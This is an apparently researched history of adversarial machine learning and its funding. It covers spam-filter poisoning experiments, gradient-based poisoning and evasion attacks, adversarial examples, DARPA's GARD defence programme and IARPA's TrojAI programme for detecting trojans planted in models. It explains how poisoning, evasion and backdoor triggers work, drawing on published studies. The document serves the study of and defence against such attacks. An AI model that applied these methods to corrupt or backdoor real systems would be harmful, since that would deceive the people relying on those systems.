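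Dalvi and colleagues mentioned counter-terrorism and aerial surveillance as possible applications, which might have interested a defence agency. The only funding they acknowledged was Pedro Domingos's Sloan Fellowship, which came from a private foundation. Meek worked at Microsoft.

Research on poisoning also predates the big grants. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report from Dalhousie University in Canada, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

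### Berkeley's classification of attacks

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, returned to the kind of detector that Denning had described. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used a network intrusion detector as their running example and asked how an adversary could make it learn the wrong thing. They classified attacks along three lines:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished model.
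- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack will settle for any error of a general kind.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that people stop using the system.

Poisoning is a causative attack, while evasion is exploratory. An intruder who slowly retrains a detector to accept one particular break-in carries out a causative, targeted integrity attack.

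Barreno and colleagues also calculated what such an attack would cost against a very simple detector. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past traffic, accepts whatever falls inside, and retrains on what it accepts. The attacker keeps submitting points at the edge of the sphere, which drags the centre towards the target. If the detector starts with N ordinary points and the attacker wants to move the centre by D radii, the number of attack points M must satisfy

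M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 ordinary points, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. The proof applies only to this toy detector, and the group called its proposed defences for real systems speculative. The group thanked the National Science Foundation and the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, a civilian counterpart to DARPA, but did not name a grant.

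### The SpamBayes experiment

Two years later the group attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) aimed to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its user would switch it off.

SpamBayes learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. It scores each word from 0 to 1:

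score(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w).

It then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value and combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the message. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam. Anything in between is marked "unsure", which is annoying for the user, who has to check it by hand.

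The attacker in this experiment could corrupt the filter without breaking into anything, because an organisation that retrains its filter every week on incoming mail will train on whatever the attacker sends. The poisoned messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words and were correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam.

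Under this formula, the attack works mainly by raising the scores of less common words, such as the names and technical terms that used to mark a message as legitimate. If the training data hold 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam has a score of 0. After 101 poisoned messages are added, the word appears in about 2 per cent of spam and 0.4 per cent of legitimate mail, so its score rises to about 0.83. A word found in 1,000 legitimate messages would reach only 0.09.

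Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on mail it hadn't seen. One version of the attack used a 98,568-word English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 of these Usenet attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training data, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

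The 1 per cent figure understates the attacker's share, because the poisoned messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 of the Usenet messages, or 2 per cent, contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting message length might have weakened the attack considerably, though the group thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

A second attack aimed to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. With 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in each target message changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets.

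The group tried two defences. The first measured how much each new message harmed the filter when added to a small training set, and rejected the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam, but it could not recognise the targeted attack, which does no harm until the bid it targets arrives. The second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but it left almost all spam marked "unsure" even when only 1 per cent of the training mail was poisoned.

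Much of the support came through TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology. Its backers included the National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and fifteen companies and other organisations. California and Siemens contributed through a state scheme for microelectronics and computing. The Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force supported DETERlab, a laboratory for cyber defence experiments. Judging by these names, the money was probably for computer security in general, and the researchers could spend it on machine learning.

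### From Berkeley to Sardinia

Blaine Nelson, the first author of the SpamBayes paper, moved to Germany and began working with Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari in Sardinia. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used calculus instead of word lists to design the malicious training examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends mostly on the training examples nearest to it. The attacker starts with an example such as a picture of a 7 labelled as a 1, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the trained model's errors, and adjusts the picture to increase them. The attacker then retrains the model and repeats the process.

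Biggio and colleagues reported examples in which an attacker raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent by adding one image to 100 training images. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data and chose the image's label, but conceded that the first assumption is generally unrealistic and that the second may fail when trusted people do the labelling.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) applied the same calculus to trained models that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. Deleting parts of a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear model. An attacker who couldn't see the model did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files.

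Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their output was "flat" in places. Small changes to a file barely moved it, so the attack's calculation had no direction to follow. When the attack also steered files towards the features of legitimate ones, it got past the networks far more often. A defender who had tried only the first version of the attack would have thought the networks were safe.

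The 2012 team thanked the region of Sardinia, Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and the German Research Foundation. The 2013 team thanked Sardinia and the Humboldt Foundation. Neither team named a defence sponsor. American public money may still have contributed indirectly, since Nelson had learned the subject at Berkeley. By 2011, when *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, described "an emerging field of study", former members of the Berkeley group were working in Tübingen and at Microsoft.

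### The companies' discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a study of how neural networks represent images, made the subject famous. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They found such changes for every network and image they tried, and the altered images, which they called "adversarial examples", were hard to tell from the originals. Changes averaging about 0.06 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 made one network mislabel every handwritten digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half the answers were still correct. Images made for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks.

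Four of the seven authors worked at Google or Facebook, and the others at New York University and the University of Montreal. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), also from Google, then proposed that networks can be fooled because they behave almost linearly, so hundreds of tiny pixel changes, each in the worst direction, add up to a large change in the output. Averaging the answers of twelve networks hardly helped, since images designed to fool just one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9 per cent. The paper's acknowledgements list colleagues and software developers but no funder.

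The companies may not have started this line of research. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio's attacks with anticipating adversarial examples in deep networks. That paper comes from Biggio's own university, but the PDF work did appear a few months before Szegedy's. Still, the Google work showed that the problem affected the image recognition models that companies were starting to build products on.

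### What the acknowledgements support

| Work | Support | What the support was for |
|---|---|---|
| Lunt and colleagues, 1988 | US Navy | Building an intrusion detector |
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Sloan Fellowship | Personal research award |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | National Science Foundation; Homeland Security | Not specified |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2008 | National Science Foundation, Air Force, Homeland Security, California, companies | Mostly general computer security |
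| Biggio and colleagues, 2012 (poisoning) | Sardinia; two German foundations | Regional research and fellowships |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 (evasion) | Sardinia; Humboldt Foundation | One project on sharing multimedia securely, another identified only by number; personal funding |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Google and Facebook, as employers | Company research |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Google, as employer | Company research |

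None of the grants that these papers identify by title had machine learning security as its stated purpose. The Sardinian project CRP-18293, which supported both of Biggio's papers, is the most likely to have had that purpose, but the acknowledgements give only its number and the regional law behind it. Among the papers on attacking models, only the SpamBayes study named a military sponsor, the Air Force, which was one of its many backers.

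If the field began in 2004, public money didn't start it, but did support much of the early work on poisoning, through grants broad enough for researchers to choose an unfashionable problem. It is harder to say how much difference the grants made. The SpamBayes experiment needed free software and a public collection of email, so the main expense was probably salaries and student places, which another grant might have covered. Acknowledgements also don't show how a centre with seventeen backers divided its money.

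Google's staff produced two of the most influential early papers without a security grant, which is some evidence against the claim that companies neglect such research. But finding a surprising attack can take a small team a few months and earns them a publication. Checking other people's defences against attackers who adapt takes longer and brings less credit. In the early papers that proposed defences, the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks used to test it.

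## DARPA's GARD programme on deceived models

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme paid several teams to build defences for machine learning models and a different team to build the tests. Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at the agency, launched it in February 2019. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argued that machine learning was entering "some of our most critical infrastructure" although its developers had given little attention to its weaknesses. Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the programme shortly before the research began.

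### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes attackers outpacing defenders. Attackers needed less and less knowledge of the model, while most defences worked only against the attack their designers had in mind. Some theorists had begun to suggest that deep neural networks would always be vulnerable to such attacks. DARPA blamed the lack of a theory of why models are vulnerable, and tests that relied on "simplistic measures" with little relevance to security.

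GARD set three objectives: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic test scenarios for finding the best defence with the resources available.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas, one for several teams developing theory and defences and one for a single team building the testbed. No organisation could win awards in both, so none would build the test for its own defence. A government evaluator would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations. Two Six Technologies, a Virginia company, built the testbed. The defence teams included Intel and Georgia Tech, according to TechSpot's *DARPA taps Intel and Georgia Tech*. Draper later counted about 15 partners in all.

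DARPA planned for GARD to run for 48 months, starting in December 2019. In the first 12 months, teams would defend models that used a single camera or microphone. In the next 18, they would add models with several sensors of the same kind, and in the last 18, models that combined different kinds, such as sound with video. Every team had to work on still images and at least one of audio and video. DARPA wanted datasets at least as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, because much earlier work had used data too simple to test a serious defence.

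### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

DARPA singled out adversarial training as the most promising existing defence. Madry and colleagues had set out the standard version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training reduces a model's average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst permitted version of each image:

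min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, ε for the limit on that change, and L for the size of the error. In each round, the training program attacks the current model to find a harmful δ for every image in a batch. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images. If the attack takes seven steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training requires about eight times the usual computation.

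Madry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness range. An ordinary model got 95.2 per cent of unaltered images right and 3.5 per cent of attacked ones. The adversarially trained model got 87.3 per cent of unaltered images right and 45.8 per cent of attacked ones.

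The defence gives up 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images to gain 42.3 points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, it reduces total harm only when attackers alter more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3), or about 16 per cent, of the images. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. The defence is probably not worthwhile for a film recommender but might well be for a car. Draper similarly says in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that policymakers need to know how much accuracy they give up and how much robustness they gain.

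DARPA criticised adversarial training for being slow and for protecting a model only against the kind of change used in training. For example, a model trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody adds a sticker to the scene.

Certified defences have a similar limit, even though they come with a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't swing many votes. If the model gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

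R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is not quite certain.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them moves each by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value under it by 0.5 has a size of about 43, nearly 70 times the guaranteed limit.

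Other certificates do cover stickers. One method classifies an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical band, and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 224 overlapping bands, each 19 pixels wide, and the sticker is 32 pixels wide. The sticker can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so it can't change the result if the winning label leads by more than 100 votes. The method reduces accuracy because each classification uses only a small part of the image.

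### How DARPA scored a defence

GARD's scoring used four measurements of the same task:

- N is accuracy without an attack.
- P is accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as Madry's.
- M is accuracy under attack with the new defence.

DARPA combined them into two scores. The "Defense Figure of Merit" is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, and the "Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense" compares its gain with the standard defence's gain:

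recovery score = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement score = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time without an attack and 10 per cent under attack. With a standard defence, its accuracy under attack rises to 40 per cent, and with a new one it rises to 50 per cent. The new defence's recovery score is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5, and its improvement score is (50 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 1.33. These scores would narrowly meet DARPA's first-phase goals for images. The recovery goals were the same for every kind of input, but the later improvement goals were much higher for sound and video.

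| Phase | Recovery goal, all inputs | Improvement goal, images | Improvement goal, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Third | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

If the new defence recovered all the lost accuracy, M would be 90 and the improvement score would be 80 / 30 = 2.67, still short of the final goal of 3. The highest possible score is (N − P) / (B − P), so a goal of 3 is within reach only where the standard defence recovers less than a third of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Madry's defence recovers 42.3 of 91.7 points, or 46 per cent, which limits the improvement score to about 2.2. No team could therefore have met DARPA's final goal for images on the field's best-known benchmark when measured against Madry's defence, which DARPA itself gave as an example of a standard defence.

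For audio and video, a final goal of 100 requires a standard defence that recovers less than 1 per cent of the loss. DARPA probably chose such a high figure because hardly any audio or video defences existed in 2019 and it expected B to be close to P. But dividing by a number close to zero makes the score change sharply with small measurement errors.

How much this mattered depends on whether teams had to meet both goals. DARPA's table gives both, but the text describes goals expressed in "the DFOM or DIBD metrics" (the initials of the two scores). A defence with full recovery would have passed if either goal was enough, but if teams needed both, their success depended partly on how badly the standard defence performed. DARPA also kept some discretion, because it planned to judge every result alongside measures such as computation, energy use and false alarms.

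DARPA's rule for random variation is also unclear. The targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of scores across random samples of inputs. Taken literally, this means a defence would pass if a tenth of its samples reached the target, but DARPA more likely meant nine-tenths.

Neither score reflects how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. N is measured on the undefended model, so a team could raise both scores with a defence that made the model noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs.

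### What DARPA ruled out

The exclusion that most affected the science barred performers from inventing attacks. DARPA wanted them to use published attacks instead. This kept the money on defence when attacks were plentiful, but it also meant that a defence could pass every test and then fail against the first attack designed for it. DARPA softened the rule by having the testbed team add newly published attacks and adapt them to the scenarios.

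Performers could not work on military systems or military data either. DARPA called GARD basic research, expected to put no restrictions on publication, and allowed foreign organisations to take part. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that IBM's contributors included a team in Ireland. Because of this openness, GARD produced no evidence on whether its defences would protect a military sensor. DARPA turned to that gap in 2025 with a programme that Bastian (2025) presented to bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

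GARD excluded data theft and attacks on privacy because they don't make a model give wrong answers. This made the programme easier to measure, but a stolen copy of a model helps an attacker deceive the original. GARD's tests covered the deception, since they included attacks designed on one model and used on another, but the programme did nothing to make the theft harder.

DARPA also left out ordinary cybersecurity, which stopped bidders from presenting conventional network protection as AI research. But this also means that no GARD score reflects the risk of an intruder replacing the model's file instead of exploiting the model's weaknesses.

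Teams could use attack detection as part of a defence but not as the whole defence. A car that detects a tampered stop sign still has to decide whether to stop, and a detector is often another model that an attacker can deceive. The rule pushed teams towards models that give the right answer under attack. Building these is harder than detecting attacks, so the rule probably reduced the number of apparent successes.

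GARD also excluded general resistance to noise, such as blur or static. DARPA reasoned that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce. A model could therefore do well in GARD and still misread a muddy sign. The programme excluded game theory too, unless a team could show that it helped with GARD's specific problems. That discouraged work in the tradition of the 2004 spam-filter study by Dalvi and colleagues.

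### The dispute over tiny changes

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues challenged the field's usual threat model in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers assumed an attacker who could change every pixel, but only too slightly for a person to notice. They asked who such an attacker would be, since somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over without hiding the change. The criticism carried some weight because Goodfellow had co-written one of the papers that made these tiny changes famous.

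TechSpot describes how researchers at the security company McAfee got a Tesla to drive 50 mph over the speed limit by putting a two-inch strip of black tape, visible from the roadside, on a speed limit sign.

The older work has a reasonable defence. A tiny change is easy to define and measure, and a model that can't withstand one is unlikely to withstand something larger. Researchers can also use such changes to learn how a model differs from human vision, whether or not anybody attacks that way. These reasons justify the research as science, but they don't show that a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 makes a car safer. Four years later, *Ares* (2022) still found that the usual threat model failed to motivate people who build machine learning systems, partly because it assumes the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, while companies worry mostly about outsiders.

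GARD tested defences in scenarios, each with a stated attacker, goal and set of limits. DARPA asked for at least one physical test in every phase. *Scenarios*, the documentation for the Armory testbed, describes the resulting scenarios. In one, the attacker puts a patch in a street scene to make a model miss pedestrians or detect objects that aren't there. In another, the attacker alters speech so that the transcript has the opposite meaning. A third combines satellite radar and optical images, and the attacker can alter only one of the two.

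In physical tests, the designers had to choose between using a real object as the attack and letting the attacker adapt to the defence. The APRICOT dataset has more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes with printed patches in them. The light, distance and camera angle are genuine, but the patches were fixed before anybody built the defence under test, so the attacker can't respond to it. Its successor, DAPRICOT, replaces the printed patches with green screens. A tester can design a patch for a particular defence and insert it by computer, using recorded lighting data to make it look printed. The designers photographed 15 scenes with three shapes of screen at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists the shapes as diamond, rectangle and octagon.

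Later scenarios used CARLA, a driving simulator, which makes it easy to change the weather or the route but makes the test less realistic. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark built in the same simulator, argues that researchers still could not compare physical attacks fairly and so could not tell how much progress they had made.

The scenarios are more realistic than adding a faint pattern to a tiny photograph, but several still assume an unlikely attacker. Some audio tests give the attacker a "perfect acoustic channel", in which the altered sound reaches the model without echo or background noise. One street test that pairs a camera with a depth sensor lets the attacker shift depth readings by up to three metres, which a flat sticker could hardly do. Every scenario also fixes the attacker's method in advance, so none can measure whether the attacker would have preferred a simpler one, such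 as knocking over the sign.

### What the published tests show

DARPA does not appear to have published final scores. Its programme page, *GARD*, lists tools and datasets but does not include whether any team met the goals in the table above. The testbed's documentation does give results for undefended models and standard defences, from which readers can calculate what the goals would have meant in practice.

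Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) covers satellite-style images. Its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers simulated streets, its *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* covers a model that tracks one pedestrian, and its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* covers speech recognition. Detection scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The tracking score measures how much the model's box overlaps the pedestrian. The speech score is one minus the word error rate. The table's last column gives the improvement score that a perfect defence would earn.

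| Test | No attack (N) | Attack, no defence (P) | Attack, standard defence (B) | Best possible improvement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, 50-pixel patch | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.139 | none: B is below P |
| Overhead images, 75-pixel patch | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 9.3 |
| Street scenes, weaker patch attack | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | none: B is below P |
| Pedestrian tracking | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | about 18 |
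| Speech recognition | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.47 | none: B is below P |

In three of the five tests, the standard defence did worse than no defence. For pictures, this defence was mostly JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, and for video and speech it was a similar kind of compression. Compression removes fine detail, which can destroy a faint pattern but leaves a bold patch intact. It also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, as when the score on clean overhead images fell from 0.284 to 0.232.

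GARD's improvement score is misleading when B is below P, because the denominator becomes negative. On the street scenes, a new defence that raised the score from 0.72 to 0.77 would get an improvement score of 0.05 / −0.08, or about −0.6. A terrible defence that lowered it to 0.47 would get −0.25 / −0.08, or about 3.1, and pass the final goal for images. The recovery score would immediately show that the second defence was terrible, which is a good reason to require both scores.

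The tests leave little doubt that undefended models are easy to deceive. By Armory's figures, the accuracy of a classifier of overhead photographs fell from 93 per cent to 6 per cent when the attacker added one fixed pattern to every image, and to 23 per cent with a single patch. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, an attack on the green-screen photographs succeeded 99 per cent of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

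Adding depth readings to a camera-only model raised its scores on street scenes, both with and without a stronger patch attack, but the model lost about as much to the attack when the attacker could alter the depth readings too. The camera-only model's score fell from 0.79 to 0.38, and the two-sensor model's fell from 0.90 to 0.50. These tests used only 20 images each, so small differences mean little.

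The documentation has no result for the stronger attack against JPEG compression on the camera-only model. That attack calculates how each pixel affects the model's output, and the testbed's version of JPEG blocks that calculation. A determined attacker could still replace the compression step with a smooth approximation, use that to calculate the patch, and then try the patch on the real system.

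### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called an adaptive attack, and adaptive attacks have broken a large number of published defences. The best-known demonstration is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine learning conferences. The inventors had generally tried adaptive attacks of their own and still overestimated their defences.

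Many of these failures resemble the false security that Biggio and colleagues saw in neural networks in 2013. A defence can make the attacker's calculation harder without making the model any more reliable. It may add a step that can't be differentiated, or random noise that changes the result of each calculation. The attacker can approximate the step, or average the calculation over many random draws. Testers can catch some of these cases by removing the limit on the attacker's changes. Accuracy should then fall to about zero, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. If it stays high, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's reliability.

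The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) concludes that tests with non-adaptive attacks are of "very limited utility". This is awkward for GARD, which told its teams not to invent attacks, because every adaptive attack is to some extent new. The evaluators seem to have interpreted the rule generously, since Armory's scenarios for images and speaker identification include adaptive attacks, and several others use customised versions of published attacks.

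GARD also tried to teach people how to test defences better. Google's researchers contributed a set of defences they knew were broken, so that others could practise on them. DARPA (2021) explained that developers often expect a defence to work against a range of attacks, then find that it fails when the attack changes slightly.

Adversarial training has held up better under this scrutiny than most defences, and progress since 2017 has come largely from doing more of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used larger models and large amounts of synthetic training data to reach about 74 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with Madry's 46. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, partly because some altered images no longer look like their original class even to people. The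 record may have risen since.

Measured against Madry's figures, a result of 74 per cent gives a recovery score of about 0.77 and an improvement score of about 1.7, though the comparison is rough because the later work used a stronger attack. That recovery score would meet DARPA's goal for the second phase but fall well short of the 0.95 set for the third, even though the test used tiny photographs and changes of 3 per cent. After five years, results were still some way short of the image goals that DARPA had hoped to reach in four. DARPA was still seeking defences against adaptive attackers in its AI Forge agenda of June 2026.

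GARD's theoretical objective fared no better. With about a year of the programme left, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that researchers still had no "good deep theoretical understanding" of the threats or their limits, and that practice was ahead of theory. He also did not expect any single defence to last, since none ever had in cyber defence. The published evidence supports this position, which is more modest than the word "Guaranteeing" in the programme's name implies.

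### The tools and who uses them

GARD's most visible products are its testing tools. In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of the Armory testbed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the APRICOT photographs and a Google collection of defences known to be broken. ART is a software library of attacks and defences, and Armory runs them on a model under repeatable conditions. Draper intended ART for people who build models and Armory for people who test them. He compared the release to cryptographers' practice of letting others try to break their work.

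IBM created ART before GARD began, so GARD deserves only part of the credit for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes Draper saying that GARD "made it better". By the time of his Open Source Initiative interview, the Linux Foundation's AI branch had given ART the status it reserves for active, widely used projects.

The Pentagon's testers were obvious users for GARD's tools, and their central office for operational testing, DOT&E, publicised them in *GARD* (2022). In March 2024, DARPA announced that it had handed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024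 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

CDAO put the tools into a testing kit called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of CDAO slides from February 2024, lists ART and Armory among about a dozen components. The kit was to begin with models that classify images or detect objects in them, as most of GARD's work had. The slides describe the Pentagon's testers as short of expertise in AI, so a ready-made kit may help them more than another defence algorithm would. HEART, a smaller version of ART, gives them a selection of its methods and an interface that requires little programming.

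This transition went better than those of many research programmes, because another office adopted the software and paid for more work on it. Two Six Technologies' *armory library*, the successor to the original testbed, acknowledges an Army contract for JATIC as well as DARPA funding. It is harder to establish what the handover has changed. CDAO's slides don't name any weapon or intelligence system that testers had examined with GARD's tools, and DefenseScoop's report doesn't name one that uses a GARD defence.

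The original Armory had five kinds of poisoning test, including several in which the attacker plants a trojan. Two Six Technologies stopped developing it as GARD ended, and *armory-testbed*, the software's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, recorded no code changes in the preceding year. According to Ecosyste.ms, the library that succeeded it specialised in evasion attacks, with poisoning planned for a future release.

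## IARPA's TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors

TrojAI, which IARPA ran for the American intelligence agencies, concerned attackers who plant a trojan in a model before its buyer receives it. DARPA's GARD programme had mostly dealt with attacks on the inputs to a finished model. IARPA presented TrojAI to possible bidders in February 2019, published the solicitation in May and started the research in 2020. In 2022 it extended the work to more kinds of model, and to removing trojans as well as finding them.

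The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026), gives the fullest account of the results. IARPA's programme manager, the testers and the four performer teams wrote it. Most of them had a stake in the results, but they are frank about what failed.

### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

An agency that buys or downloads a model usually can't see its training data or watch the training. TrojAI therefore gave its teams finished models and asked them to determine whether each contained a trojan. The programme largely did not cover searching training data for poisoned examples.

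IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A trojan could make the model classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The attacker's troops could then wear the patch whenever they wanted to be classified as civilians.

### The contest, step by step

TrojAI ran as a series of contests, called rounds, each on one kind of model. Majurski, Juba and colleagues write in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* that the testers, who came mainly from NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had to run the contest and produce sets of models for the teams to examine.

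The testers trained 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans. In the early image rounds they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels of those pictures. Many of these triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. To build in such a condition, the testers also trained the model on correctly labelled pictures with the polygon on other signs. Some triggers instead tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter.

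A model without a trojan may still misread signs because it was badly trained or because an evasion attack fooled it, and either could mislead a detector. The testers tried to limit such errors by keeping the models' accuracy high and using adversarial training, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three groups. They published the first group, labelled as clean or trojaned, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two hidden. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models and two hidden groups of 100 each. Later rounds generally gave teams far fewer published models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned.

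Each team uploaded its detector as a software container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run. A NIST server checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each container to a machine with no network connection, and ran it there on the hidden models. This kept containers from sending the hidden models out. It also kept researchers from examining the models by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically.

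For each hidden model, the detector returned an estimated probability that the model had a trojan. The server calculated the team's score and posted it on a public leaderboard. A team could try again roughly every 12 hours. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter, but Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside involvement than they got.

### How a detector earned its score

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is trojaned, its penalty is −ln p when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the goal was half of that. The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. For a clean model, it is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 6.9 when p is 0.999.

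Teams learned to improve their cross-entropy scores without getting better at finding trojans. In one malware round, a detector that output only 0 or 0.92 had the best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another submission was better at telling trojaned models from clean ones, but its cross-entropy was worse, at 0.244.

The programme then changed its main metric to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

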